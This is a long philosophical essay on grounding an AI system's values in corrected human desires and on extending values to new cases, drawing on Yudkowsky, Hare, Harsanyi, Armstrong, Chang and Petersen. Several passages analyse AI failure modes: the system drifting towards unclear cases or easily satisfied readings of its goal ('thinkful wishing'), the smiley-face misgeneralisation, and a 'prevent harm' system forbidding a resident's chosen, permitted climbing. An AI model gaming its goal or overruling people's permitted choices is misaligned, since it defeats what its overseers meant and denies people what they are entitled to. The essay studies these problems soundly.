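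Yudkowsky preferred this to a list of moral principles because the programmers might get the principles wrong. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are building such an AI and sincerely fear making a moral mistake. Advising them to adopt his values would be useless, but he could advise them to extrapolate what they would think if they knew more, and to include everybody. He thinks they would give him the same advice, so he tries to follow it.

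In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) reach the same proposal by eliminating alternatives. They imagine a Golem Genie that will enforce any moral theory you give it throughout the universe, exactly as you state it. If you tell it to maximise pleasure, it may fill the universe with tiny minds that repeat one pleasant experience forever. If you tell it to minimise human suffering, it may painlessly kill everyone. If you give it a set of rules instead, the rules can conflict or fail to cover a case. Muehlhauser and Helm don't claim to have tested every theory, but they infer that human values are too complex for anyone to have stated them adequately.

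They also cite evidence that people don't know their own values well. In one experiment, researchers asked men which of two women's faces was more attractive and then, by sleight of hand, gave them the photograph they had rejected. Very few noticed the swap, and the others readily explained why they had chosen that face. Some said they liked her smile, though they had originally picked a solemn face. A quick choice between two strangers is weak evidence about anyone's deepest commitments, but the experiment suggests that a machine shouldn't rely on the reasons people give.

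Muehlhauser and Helm think extrapolation, in which the machine works out what people would want on reflection, could help with this. It would leave room for moral progress, and it might remove contradictions within a person's values and bring different people's values closer together. It might also make values simpler and so easier to put into a machine. This last hope seems doubtful, since people who learn more about music often end up with more complicated tastes. Their example of convergence is also awkward. Johnny wants to worship Jesus and Abir wants to worship Allah, and their desires might converge if somebody informed them that neither exists. But Johnny and Abir would both deny that this is true. The AI's builders have to trust its answers to such questions before they let it correct anyone's desires.

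### Standing in everybody's place

Petra has a mistake to correct, but Colin may not. Under an impartial procedure, he would consider the eviction from the family's side as well as his own.

Hare held that moral judgements are prescriptions as well as universalizable, so whoever sincerely makes one wants people to act on it. In *Freedom and reason*, he describes a man who wants to imprison his debtor but is himself in debt to a third person. If the man says that creditors ought to imprison people who can't pay, he is prescribing his own imprisonment. Most people would then withdraw the judgement. Even if the man owed nothing, he would have to imagine being the debtor, with the debtor's wants.

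Hare recognised that a fanatic could resist this argument. His example is a Nazi who sincerely wants to be killed if he turns out to be Jewish. Colin is a fanatic of this kind if he really would accept eviction in the family's position. Logic can't change his mind, and Hare could only reply that such people are rare.

In his later book *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare argued that properly imagining another person's position changes what we want. If Colin fully grasps what it is like to be someone who wants to stay at strength 4, he comes to want just as strongly to be allowed to stay if he were that person. Once he has done this for all thirteen people, their conflict becomes a conflict among his own desires, and he resolves it in favour of the strongest total. A lone fanatic would now have to want the eviction at a strength above 16 to prevail over the family. But nine neighbours at strength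 2 each outweigh the family by 18 to 16, so Colin can prescribe eviction after considering everyone's position impartially, without being a fanatic.

John Harsanyi's version uses chance. In the essay that Sen and Williams reprint, he says that a person makes a moral judgement when she chooses between arrangements as if she had an equal chance of being anyone in them, with that person's tastes as well as his circumstances. An observer of the street would therefore rate each outcome x by its average:

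V(x) = (1/13) × [u₁(x) + u₂(x) + … + u₁₃(x)]

where u₁(x) is how well x satisfies the first person, and so on. If a satisfied desire scores its strength and a frustrated one scores 0, then

V(family leaves) = 18/13 ≈ 1.38

V(family stays) = 16/13 ≈ 1.23

The observer has nine chances in thirteen of being a neighbour and only four of being in the family, so she takes the risk. When the number of people is fixed, averaging gives the same ranking as adding up. Harsanyi would have excluded malicious desires first, but he bases that exclusion on goodwill, and the equal chance does not require it.

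John Rawls argued that somebody who didn't know which position he would occupy should guard against the worst one. Suppose a frustrated desire now counts as a loss equal to its strength. The worst position is −4 if the family leaves and −2 if they stay, so the cautious observer lets them stay. This protects the family however many neighbours want them gone at strength 2. But if Colin alone wanted them gone at strength 5, he would be in the worst position if they stayed, so the observer would evict them. Rawls avoided this by comparing people's shares of things such as liberties, opportunities and income, so a strong hatred would give Colin no extra claim. But an observer who compares those shares is no longer judging outcomes by how far they satisfy desires.

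Railton combines impartiality with correction. He counts an act as morally right to the extent that it approaches what would be rational if everyone's interests counted equally and everyone were fully informed. This version of the position favours the family most. Petra's false belief no longer counts, and with only three hostile neighbours left at strength 2, the family stays by 16 to 6. But if those three hated the family at strength 6, the total for eviction would again be 18, against 16 for staying, with no false belief left to correct.

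### Hatred that survives

Brandt accepted that some desires would resist the treatment because people had learned them too firmly at an early age, and his definition makes these desires rational. Sennett considers this a serious mistake, because the desires of a compulsive eater who knows the dangers, or of an alcoholic who has already lost his job and family, would then be rational. Colin's hatred could also be rational if he had absorbed it from his parents. Sennett suggests a third category for desires that facts neither weaken nor support. This would avoid calling Colin's hatred rational, but the designer would still have to decide whether to count it.

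*Brandt's Instrumentalism* distinguishes two readings of the test. On the first, surviving the test is what makes a desire rational, so Colin's hatred counts as rational. On the second, survival is only evidence that the desire was already rational. A defender could then say that the test is imperfect and Colin's hatred survived it without being rational, but would need to explain what, other than surviving the test, makes a desire rational.

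Railton allows that some people may be made so that they can flourish only through things the rest of us find repulsive, and he thinks denying this would be wishful thinking. He would rather say that something cruel can be good for a person and still be morally wrong. That seems more honest than insisting that every sadist is mistaken about some fact. But it means that the family's protection has to come from counting their interests too, and if enough hatred survives correction, it can outweigh those interests.

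A defender may reply that hatred rarely survives reflection. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* gives the example of someone who campaigns against green shoes and believes he does so out of goodness. If he could read a printout of his emotions, he would find mostly bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and would change his mind. This is plausible for people who want to be good. Muehlhauser and Helm even imagine a sociopath who reads about altruism and wishes he wanted to help others. Colin, however, would be satisfied with what the printout showed, so it would not change his mind.

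Yudkowsky hopes that such people's wishes will cancel out. Hatreds on the two sides of a conflict oppose each other, whereas Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes add up. This works when groups hate each other about equally. But the neighbours all hate the same family, so their wishes add up just as Gandhi's and King's do.

Yudkowsky admits that his scheme could go badly wrong. Suppose only 20% of people, once extrapolated, cared about fairness. The other 80% might let anyone with enough computing power create innocent minds and torture them, since they would lose nothing by it. When a reader said he was uncomfortable with this possibility, Yudkowsky replied that an AI can learn about an inalienable right only from people who believe in it. If the programmers wrote in their own list, they would be imposing it on humanity, and he expected to get at least three rights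 out of ten wrong. A believer in rights can accept all of this and still think that omitting a right against torture is a worse risk than including it. Yudkowsky considers omission the safer mistake because a later majority could add a missing right, whereas anything the programmers build in at the start is harder to remove. But a majority that had no objection to torture wouldn't see the omission as a mistake, so it would have no reason to add the right.

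### Advisers who can't compare, and people who don't converge

An adviser who compares two lives needs to know what each would be like, but it may be impossible to know some lives together. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, recalls raising this problem in 1994, and Velleman, Loeb and Rosati published related criticisms between 1988 and 1995. Sobel's example is a first kiss. An adviser who had experienced many of your possible first kisses could no longer know what another would be like for someone who had never kissed anybody. Likewise, Petra-Plus can't remember thirty years of friendship with the family and also know how life without them feels to somebody who never had that friendship.

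Railton hopes to reach the fully informed adviser by small steps. We often know how one new fact would change a person's desires, and many such steps might add up to full information. He grants that this works only if the order of the steps doesn't affect the result, and calls this condition "a big 'if'". Petra, for example, might forgive the family if she learned about the tools first, but if she first learned that the boy had once damaged her fence, she might put the missing tools down to a lucky escape and stay hostile.

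This difficulty matters little for modest corrections. Lonnie-Plus doesn't need to have lived every possible life to advise against milk, and Petra needs only one fact. Sobel himself still considers informed desires the most plausible basis for a theory of well-being, though he admits that serious objections remain. But an AI that extrapolated people's desires a long way would need to compare very different lives, as would Hare's judge and Harsanyi's observer, who also have to compare lives across people. Railton assumes that fully informed people would largely agree about whether it would matter more to be one person with one interest satisfied or another person with a different interest satisfied. If they didn't, each observer of the street could reach a different total.

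People may also keep disagreeing about what to do, however much they learn. Smith holds that when we talk about reasons for action, we assume that all fully rational people would converge on the same desires. If they wouldn't, he would have to conclude that there are no such reasons. Learning the facts settles a disagreement that exists only because someone is mistaken, as with Petra's tools. But Petra and Colin could both learn that the family has nowhere else to go, and she might relent while he looked forward to it.

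Yudkowsky accepts that humanity may not want anything coherent. He would let programmers try a few reasonable definitions of "want" to see if any produced agreement, but he insists that the AI must shut down safely rather than force an answer. Shutting down is sensible for a machine that could remake the world. But a city can hardly put off repairing its drains until the neighbours' extrapolated desires agree, so the system needs some way of deciding in the meantime.

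### Which corrections to make

In their accounts of how to correct desires, Brandt excludes the influence of praise and blame, Smith adds a requirement of coherence, and Yudkowsky adds people's wishes about what sort of people to be. Each choice can change the resulting values, and a critic will suspect that the designer chose the corrections to get values he already accepted.

David Enoch developed this objection in "Why Idealize?" (2005). If you want to know the time, it makes sense to check your watch's battery, because there is a correct time for the watch to show. But if the time were whatever your watch showed, a flat battery couldn't make it wrong. Similarly, Enoch sees no reason to improve a person's desires before consulting them if things are good for her because she desires them. Improving them makes sense only if they are meant to track what is good independently of them.

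Sobel replies that better information makes a desire more truly a desire for its object. Someone finding out which ice cream he likes best may rinse his mouth between samples. He only wants to taste each flavour as it is, and needn't believe in a correct favourite independent of his tastes. Similarly, someone who wants a thing because she misunderstands it wants the thing as she imagines it, which isn't what she would get. Enoch answered him in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, but Sobel's point does seem to justify correcting Petra, because she imagines she would be getting rid of a thief.

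Sobel's reply doesn't justify every correction. Smith's demand for coherence isn't about what an option is like, since a person can know exactly what two things are like and still want both when she can't have both. Sobel's reply also doesn't explain why an extrapolated Fred should have less hatred. Yudkowsky answers that Fred himself wants to hate less. Yudkowsky applies the same rule to wisdom. An AI can't simply extrapolate people towards greater wisdom, because it has to learn from them what counts as wise. It can ask what they would count as wise if they knew more, and then ask those wiser selves the same question.

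Arbital also warns that the things that could change your mind might include a rotating spiral that effectively hacks your brain, so the AI must distinguish valid arguments from things that merely have an effect on you. It is supposed to use a distinction you would endorse, but which distinction you endorse, like Bob's answer about the conspiracy theories, could depend on whether the AI asked before or after you had seen the spiral.

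The middle position counts as desire-based only if it can justify each correction by something the person already wants. Correcting facts usually passes this test. Fred, for example, wants the diamond, so he has a use for the truth about the boxes. Ruth would welcome a correction that made her act more fairly. Colin would also welcome the facts, at least where they helped him, but not a correction that reduced his hatred.

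Equal weight for everybody is the hardest to justify in this way, because Colin doesn't want the family's desires to count as much as his own. Yudkowsky has an argument that might persuade him. If someone else is building the AI, Colin can't expect that person to put him in charge, so the best general advice he can give is to count everyone. But this gives Colin no reason to count the family if he and his friends control the system. Railton concedes the point. He describes a knave who knows that his conduct is unjust and asks why that should matter to him. Railton thinks the knave is neither confused nor irrational, but that what he does is still wrong. On this view, equal weight is part of what makes a judgement moral, whatever the knave wants, and a designer who builds it in is relying on a generalised value.

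A defender of desires would also have to accept whatever result the procedure gives. If the corrected and impartial total still favoured eviction, a designer who kept adjusting the procedure until the family could stay would be relying on fairness all along. Yudkowsky mostly rules out such adjustments. He forbids programmers to steer a running extrapolation, although they may switch it off, and he considers appointing a Last Judge who would look at the outcome and answer only yes or no. The judge might say no because the AI had misread what people want, which a defender of desires could accept. But Yudkowsky also says that there are things he would decline to help with even if people's extrapolated wishes agreed on them. A judge who stopped the AI for that reason would be applying a standard that doesn't depend on people's desires, even corrected ones.

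## How a value is extended to new cases, and how that goes wrong

Suppose the city decides that its system must treat every household fairly. A year later, a resident starts using a wheelchair and asks for a ramp from her door to the pavement. It would cost £3,000, and nobody on the street has ever had one. The city chose a general value so that the system could deal with unforeseen requests, but "treat every household fairly" doesn't mention ramps. The system could work out what effects the ramp would have, or it could compare the request with past decisions that people called fair, but either method can mislead it.

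### Inferring one value from another

The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx values not having a scorpion in his bedroom. He has never had to run away from one, so a machine that studied his behaviour would find no evidence of this value and would have to predict it. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, he calls this the value generalisation problem. A machine's model of a person can be right about every value she has been able to show and still be wrong about all the others.

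Interpreting a person's choices more carefully can help a machine work out what they meant to choose, but not how they feel about things they have never encountered. For example, if Ben takes a can of anchovies off the shelf, a machine with evidence that he hates anchovies can guess that he mistook them for tuna. Statistics can help with unfamiliar things when plenty of similar people have faced the same situation, which is how Spotify recommends new bands. They help much less with highly personal situations, and not at all with events that have never happened. This problem grows with a machine's power, because a system that picks songs needs very little information about its user, while one that could cause a new kind of catastrophe would need information about how people feel about that catastrophe.

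De Font-Reaulx's answer starts from the fact that people make such predictions easily. He doesn't know Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom either, because scorpions threaten health and almost everybody values health. Many values are instrumental in this way, meaning that people hold them because of what they lead to. Other values are intrinsic, and people hold them for their own sake. He combines the two in a formula for the value of an outcome o:

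V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + … + Impact(o, xₙ)

Here r(o) is the intrinsic value of o, and each Impact is the difference that o makes to another outcome the person cares about:

Impact(o, x) = [V(x)P(x|o) + V(¬x)P(¬x|o)] − [V(x)P(x|¬o) + V(¬x)P(¬x|¬o)]

P(x|o) is how likely she thinks x is if o happens, and ¬ means "not". The first bracket is what she can expect if o happens, and the second is what she can expect if it doesn't.

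De Font-Reaulx's example is Miriam, who gets vaccinated because she doesn't want flu. He gives no figures, but suppose that flu is worth −100 to her and no flu is worth 0. She thinks her risk is 10% if she has the vaccine and 40% if she doesn't. If she sees nothing good in the injection itself, then

V(vaccinated) = 0 + [(−100 × 0.1) + (0 × 0.9)] − [(−100 × 0.4) + (0 × 0.6)] = −10 + 40 = 30

If she were already immune, both brackets would be 0 and the vaccine would be worth nothing to her. The full version counts only the effects of o. For example, cough sweets in the cupboard are a sign of flu, but throwing them away doesn't prevent it.

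An ordinary utility function could record the 30 but not the reason for it. A machine could predict from the reason, but not from the number alone, that Miriam would lose interest if the vaccine stopped working and that she would also welcome some other protection against flu.

De Font-Reaulx invites readers to replace "value" with "desire" or "preference", and the formula works just as well. This weakens the objection to building a system on desires that they are too particular to guide it in new cases. If the woman in the wheelchair wants to get to work, and a ramp would make that much easier, the system can infer that she wants a ramp without consulting any principle.

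The formula can extend Colin's hostility too. Suppose he values the family's leaving at 50 and their staying at 0, and a nasty rumour would raise the chance of their leaving from 10% to 30%. He would then value the rumour at 0.3 × 50 − 0.1 × 50 = 10, even if nobody has thought of starting it. The formula therefore generalises a value across cases but not across persons.

The formula also takes intrinsic values as given. It can derive the badness of a new poison from the poison's effects on health, but it can't explain why anyone cares about the last item in such a chain. De Font-Reaulx quotes Hume's remark that a man can say he exercises for his health, and wants health because sickness is painful, but can't say why he hates pain. If the city values fairness for its own sake, the system has to decide whether refusing the ramp is unfair in itself, regardless of what the refusal would cause.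 If a designer instead treated fairness as instrumental, perhaps as a means to trust between neighbours, unfair treatment that nobody discovered wouldn't matter because it wouldn't damage trust, and few people who care about fairness would accept that.

### Two rules for the same past

The system could instead learn what counts as fair from decisions that people have already judged. Two rules could fit all of them:

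| Decision | People's judgement | Rule 1: spend the same on every household | Rule 2: bring every household up to the same standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two houses each need £200 of pipe repairs, and the city spends £200 on each | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| The city repairs one of the two houses and not the other | Unfair | Unfair | Unfair |
| The city refuses a £200 repair to a family because the neighbours dislike them, but does everyone else's | Unfair | Unfair | Unfair |
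| One resident needs a £3,000 ramp, nobody else needs anything, and the city builds it | None yet | Unfair | Fair |

A thousand more cases like the first three wouldn't help us choose between the rules, because the households in all of them need the same things. A past case in which needs differed could rule out the first rule, but other rules would still fit. For example, one rule might cover whatever people need and another whatever they strongly want. These would give different answers if a man asked for a motorbike ramp that he strongly wanted but didn't need.

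Yudkowsky made this argument about machine learning in *Magical Categories* (2008). Bill Hibbard had proposed training simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then making that the basic value of more intelligent machines. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard replied that any machine so intelligent could easily tell a smiley face from a person. Yudkowsky agreed, but denied that this ability would determine which of them the machine counted as smiling. If the machine learns from photographs of smiles labelled "yes" and photographs of frowns, cats, a boat and a car labelled "no", both "smiling people" and "anything shaped like a smile" fit its examples.

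An enormous number of rules fit any realistic set of examples. A black-and-white picture 256 pixels on each side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible pictures, and the number of ways to sort those into yes and no is 2 raised to the power of that number. Which of the rules that fit a machine learns depends on its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some patterns to others.

Testing the machine on further examples may not reveal the mistake. Yudkowsky tells a story, which he says may not be true, about researchers who trained a network to spot camouflaged tanks. They trained it on half of their 200 photographs, and it sorted the other half perfectly. But it did no better than chance in the army's tests, because the researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones. Similarly, the street's system could pass any number of tests on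 pipe repairs whichever rule it followed.

Sometimes the examples don't contain the answer. Yudkowsky mentions Terri Schiavo, an American woman who was still breathing, on life support, after severe brain damage. A machine couldn't learn from pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece whether switching off her life support would be murder. Nobody there was in her condition, so the considerations that matter in her case had never affected how anyone sorted the living from the dead. People had to work out the answer by arguing about it.

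Microscopic smiley faces are a less worrying example now than in 2008. Heylighen argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) that language models absorb human values along with human knowledge, because they learn from text that people wrote. A model trained this way is much more likely to sort smiles as people do, and its training data probably also covers wheelchairs. But people have written in favour of both rules in the table, and when a question is unsettled, a model can only learn that people disagree.

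### When the concepts change

*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer co-written by the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong, describes the ability a machine would need to extend a concept or goal safely from the context in which it was defined to a more general one. This is difficult because of what the primer calls model splintering, in which the features or concepts a system relies on shift as the world changes. The AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) mentions two mild examples. Physicists had to decide what "mass" meant after special relativity, and a machine that recognises hot dogs may have to classify some new combination of sausage and bread.

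Armstrong's slides *"Generalised" models* contain a harder example, a Croatian, communist, Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s. His loyalties were compatible as long as Yugoslavia was communist and Croatia was part of it. When the country broke up, he had to choose between them. His earlier behaviour may not have shown which he would keep, and he may not have known himself.

The word "household" could cause a similar problem. Suppose the system counts households by address, and two families then move into one house. They might receive one share of the city's services or two. According to Rane, Sucholutsky and Ho (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, what people value, and even what they can value, depends on the concepts they use to understand a situation. Their formal analysis indicates that a machine that ignores this can get people's values systematically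 wrong, and they propose that it infer concepts and values together. If the residents count households by family and the system counts them by address, it could learn that the residents want equal shares and still give each of the two families half a share.

In *Value generalisation 2* (2026), Armstrong argues that machines will find values harder to extend than factual concepts. A machine can test a factual concept against the world and drop it if it is useless, but it has no such test for values. For example, a machine that came to describe everything in terms of atoms might have no further use for the concept of a human being, but if it was supposed to look after human beings, it would have to replace that concept with something else.

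*Value generalisation theory of change*, another of Armstrong's 2026 posts, gives the example of "prevent human suffering". People know what this means in typical cases, but nobody can define it for hive minds or for imperfect computer copies of people. Armstrong adds that a machine maximising its score will tend to move towards the unclear cases, where it can satisfy the definition without achieving what people meant. In *The Lord of the Rings*, Frodo didn't need to be told that he couldn't destroy the ring by renaming his house Mount Doom and throwing the ring in the fireplace, and Armstrong would like machines to understand instructions in the same way.

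Armstrong thinks people extend a value to a new case by noticing that the case is unusual, picking out the features that matter and then weighing them. He thinks language models are good at the weighing but depend too much on the description they receive. His example draws on the story in which Plato defined man as a featherless biped and Diogenes responded by holding up a plucked chicken. Armstrong told a Claude model that Diogenes was gripping a small, pale fellow and arguing that the fellow was too stupid to be human. The model insisted that the fellow was human and even recommended using a chicken instead, without asking whether the fellow might be a chicken.

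One misleading prompt is weak evidence. A commenter pointed out that Diogenes' audience could see the bird while the model had only a few words, and a person reading the same words might well have made the same mistake. But the street's system will also depend on descriptions. If the woman's request is described to it as "resident wants £3,000 of extra paving", it may apply the right rule and still refuse her. Armstrong has a research plan for building the missing ability into machines but hasn't fully disclosed how it would work. He also admits that people who expect ordinary progress to solve the problem can read the evidence as supporting their view.

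### One value carried too far

A system can also apply a value where it doesn't belong. In *Fake Utility Functions* (2007), Yudkowsky criticises people who believe that a superintelligent machine needs only one simple principle, such as maximising complexity. A supporter of this principle, asked what would happen to mothers' love for their children, might reply that the machine would recognise the relationship as complex and encourage it. Yudkowsky points out that a machine that really maximised complexity would look for something more complex. The reply also shows that the supporter values love for its own sake, since he recommends complexity because it would protect love. If he valued only complexity, he would have to say that love matters only because it is complex.

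The same test applies to a designer who wants a machine to satisfy desires and do nothing else. If she recommends this because it would usually keep people safe and free, she already values safety and freedom.

Yudkowsky thinks that leaving out a single value could be catastrophic even if the machine had all the others. His example is Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands", in which machines want everything for people except control over their own lives. De Font-Reaulx mentions Yudkowsky's essay when describing the view that human values are too messy to predict, and he rejects the claim that they are irreducibly complex. But the two positions are largely compatible, because people may derive many of their values from other values and still have a long list of intrinsic ones.

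Suppose Nadia wants to spend the summer rock climbing, and the city's system decides who may use the local cliffs. Its only value is "prevent harm". Climbing raises her chance of a serious injury from 0 to 1%, and the system counts a serious injury as −1,000:

V(climbing) = 0.01 × (−1,000) = −10

Staying at home scores 0, so the system refuses. It would also refuse if the risk were one in a million, since −0.001 is still less than 0. By the same reasoning, it would stop her from crossing the road to see a friend. If climbing is also worth 25 in itself, the formula gives

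V(climbing) = 25 + 0.01 × (−1,000) = 15

and the system lets her climb.

But adding her enjoyment to the sum doesn't give her control over the decision. At a 4% risk the total would be 25 − 40 = −15. If those are Nadia's own numbers, she has reason to stay at home and the system doesn't need to forbid anything. If she would count an injury as −300, though, her own total is 25 − 12 = 13, and the system would be overruling her. To protect her choice, the designer needs to add the value that people may take risks with their own bodies. This value limits where "prevent harm" applies, but it wouldn't permit Nadia to loosen someone else's rope.

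A defender of desires can fairly say that Nadia's wish to climb showed that the value had gone too far. A designer who never asked people what they wanted would miss such mistakes. But people also complain when a value correctly forbids something, as Colin does about fairness. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* points out that extending a concept carefully can require people to revise what they already do, as when someone who thought eating meat was acceptable decides that it is wrong. One of Yudkowsky's readers recommended trying to reduce one's morality to a few stated values and looking for mismatches between the two. He often found that he needed to change his morality rather than the stated values.

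A designer can at least check whether the reason for a value still holds in the new case. The city has to treat households alike partly because it has power over them all and taxes them all. A resident who invites only her friends to a birthday party has no such power, so the city's standard of fairness doesn't entitle anyone to an invitation. The woman who wants a ramp is asking the city, so the reason holds in her case. This check won't always settle the matter, because people also disagree about the reasons for their values. Heylighen asks whether drugs, junk food and abortion count as harmful, and whether an AI system that avoids harm should refuse to help people find them.

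### Options that no scale can rank

Heylighen defines values as "systematic preferences", or criteria by which people judge some options better than others and consistently choose the best. He calls a value absolute if it always requires or always forbids something, such as the rule that parents must never sexually abuse their children. He thinks most values are relative and only help people choose among acceptable options. On this view, the system that kept Nadia at home treated "prevent harm" as an absolute value. If it had treated it as a relative one, it might only have recommended the safer of two equally good climbs.

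Under Heylighen's definition, a value must apply across cases but need not apply across people, so Colin's hostility would count as a value if he acted on it consistently. A designer who builds on desires could accept the definition without changing anything. But Heylighen also says no one could write such preferences down in full. A shopper may care about price, safety, beauty, sustainability and much else, and the list grows as she thinks about it. Even with a fixed list of 24 criteria, she couldn't say exactly how elegant a chair is, or whether sustainability matters three times as much as safety or only one and a half times.

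The philosopher Ruth Chang argues in a 2025 workshop draft, *Aligning AI with Human Values*, that AI design misdescribes values in two ways. (She is not the Chang who criticised Hare and Dworkin.) One mistake is to replace a value with something measurable that isn't itself a value. Amazon wanted a program to find the best job applicants and had it look for people who resembled successful past employees. Most of those employees were men, so the program marked down applicants who mentioned women's clubs. Another program was supposed to find the sickest patients but predicted how much their care would cost. Black patients tended to get the same care only when they were much sicker, so the program missed more than half of the Black patients it should have picked.

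Chang holds that no substitute for a value, such as equal spending for fairness, works across a wide range of circumstances. Equal spending matches fairness only until households need different things. She would have machines process people's considered judgements about value, with separate programs for kinds of choice in which different things matter. These judgements are still examples, so more than one rule can fit them, but a program that handles only housing repairs will encounter fewer unexpected cases than one that runs a city.

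The other mistake concerns comparison. Designers assume that if two options are comparable at all, then one is better or they are equally good. Chang's counterexamples include a choice between two very different careers, A and B, where neither seems better. Suppose A⁺ is the same as A but with slightly better pay:

1. A⁺ is better than A.
2. If A and B were equally good, A⁺ would also be better than B.
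3. But the slightly better pay doesn't make A⁺ better than B.
4. So A and B are not equally good.

People can still compare A and B sensibly, and Chang calls such options "on a par". A single utility number for each option can't represent this, because if A and B both score 50, then A⁺ scores more than 50 and ranks above B.

A critic may suspect that the person just doesn't know which career is better. Chang replies that someone who has just tasted two teas has all the information she needs, and can still judge that neither is tastier and that a small improvement to one wouldn't make it tastier than the other. Another critic may say that "better" is vague. Chang answers that people can settle a vague case arbitrarily, for example by stipulating what counts as a bus, but shouldn't decide by coin toss whether a child goes into foster care. This answer is less convincing. A coin toss might be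 wrong there because the child deserves more careful thought, however the options compare. Because the tea example is about taste, parity would be just as much a problem for a designer who builds on desires.

Chang proposes that people settle such cases by committing to a value. Suppose a hiring program rates Arun, who is very productive, and Bing, who is a creative team player, as on a par. It reports this to the hiring committee. If the committee commits to productivity, the program increases the weight of productivity just enough to put Arun ahead without changing its earlier rankings. Later, it may rank Charlie above Delicia because he is slightly more productive, though it would previously have rated them as on a par.

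On this view, how a value applies to a new case is sometimes open until somebody decides. Chang insists that people must actually make the commitment, and that even a perfect prediction of what the committee would choose isn't enough, because she thinks committing to something gives it value it didn't have before. Colin and his friends still can't make eviction right by committing to it, since a commitment adds value in this way only when the options are already on a par.

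### Reasoning about the goal itself

If neither past examples nor a formula can fully specify a value, a machine may have to reason about what the value is. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that this is true of any complex final goal, meaning one the machine pursues for its own sake. Even to "make as many paperclips as possible", the machine would need to know whether staples count, whether a paperclip can be 20 nanometres long, and whether something still counts as a paperclip if there is no paper left to clip. Nobody could answer every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn its goal.

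It seems impossible to learn a final goal. *Machines learning values* (Petersen, 2020) uses the example of AlphaZero, a chess program that learned to value its queen because keeping the queen usually helps it win, and that will sacrifice the queen when doing so helps more. If a machine corrected its final goal in the same way, by some further standard, that standard would be its real final goal. Changing the goal without any standard would be arbitrary and wouldn't count as learning.

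Petersen (2016) argues that people often begin with a goal too vague to pursue and make it more specific by reasoning. When a council asks whether fairness requires ramps, it is partly looking for a means to fairness and partly deciding what fairness is. It judges possible answers by coherence, or how well its aims, beliefs and particular judgements fit together. For example, if the council already gives free bus passes to older people, it can't easily hold that fairness means spending the same on everyone.

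A machine could do something similar with probabilities, in a model that Petersen takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Suppose the street's system is 70% confident that fairness means the same standard for every household and 30% confident that it means equal spending. The ramp scores +10 on the first reading and −10 on the second, so its expected value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4, and the system builds it. The system's final goal, to do whatever fairness requires, stays the same while its beliefs about fairness change.

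In his 2020 paper, Petersen warns that such a machine may drift towards goals that are easy to satisfy, which he calls "thinkful wishing" and compares to sour grapes. When only one resident needs anything, the city can satisfy equal spending by doing nothing, so a system that wanted a high score would have a motive to believe that equal spending is the right reading. As a remedy, Petersen suggests blending many simpler values into a complex final value, though he presents this only as a sketch.

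His 2016 paper also makes the bolder claim that reasoning of this kind could make a superintelligent machine ethical. A machine that pursues a goal over time has to cooperate with its own future versions. Because software can be copied and altered, he thinks there is no sharp line between a machine's future self and a separate successor, or between its own goals and its designers'. It would therefore try to make its goals cohere with its designers' goals and eventually with everyone's, so the paperclip machine would end up making useful paperclips. He says that making goals cohere in this way is much the same as reasoning ethically.

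The philosopher Allan Gibbard objected to an earlier argument of this kind, saying that a Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible could be perfectly coherent. Petersen takes the objection seriously, so he relies on the claim that the line between one agent and another is blurred. But a machine could understand its designers' goals without adopting them, as a con artist understands his victim's hopes. Petersen puts the chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical at about 30%. He also concedes that his argument wouldn't apply to a machine whose goal was simple enough to specify exactly, such as making objects of one alloy and one shape.

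His more modest claim, that a machine must reason about a complex goal to learn it, doesn't rely on any of this. But the result of such reasoning depends on the judgements it starts from. If the city had always turned down residents who used wheelchairs and nobody had objected, refusing the ramp would be consistent with everything the system had learned.

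## What a machine can learn from choices and feedback

This kind of reasoning starts from judgements, which have to reach the machine as data. Engineers mostly use records of what people do and ratings of what a model produces. Both can reflect a person's fairness or honesty, but they also reflect her habits, moods and mistakes.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) write in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that engineers often prefer this to copying what a person does, because the machine may have to outperform that person or work in a new environment.

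Suppose the city wants its system to learn from an experienced caretaker. The system first needs a description of his job, meaning the situations he meets, the actions open to him and what each action leads to. It then observes what he does. Finally, it searches for rewards that would make his actions sensible. Early methods picked the reward function under which his way of working beat the alternatives by the widest margin. Later ones usually allow for slips, by assuming that the probability of his choosing an option c rises with its expected utility U(c):

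P(c) ∝ exp(β × U(c))

Here β measures how reliably he picks the better option. At β = 0 he chooses at random, and as β grows he almost never picks the worse one. If he fixes a burst pipe before peeling paint on 45 mornings out of 50, then

exp(β × [U(pipe) − U(paint)]) = 45/5 = 9

and so β × [U(pipe) − U(paint)] = ln 9 ≈ 2.2. If the system sets β at 1, it infers a difference of 2.2 between the two jobs. If it sets β at 2, it infers a difference of 1.1. The 50 mornings can't tell it which is right, so its answer already depends on an assumption about how well he chooses.

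These data record the caretaker's desire in the behavioural sense, which is his disposition to fix pipes first. He may do so because he values sparing families from damp, because he dislikes painting, or because he knows that his supervisor checks the pipes. Any of these motives would produce the same choices on the 45 mornings, but if his motive is the supervisor's checks, he might behave quite differently once the supervisor retires.

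### Fitting a reward to judgements

In RLHF, raters pick the better of two replies, A and B. Engineers then train a second model, the reward model, to give each reply a score r that predicts such picks. The standard link between scores and picks is the Bradley-Terry formula, which is the caretaker's formula with two options and β set at 1:

P(A ≻ B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

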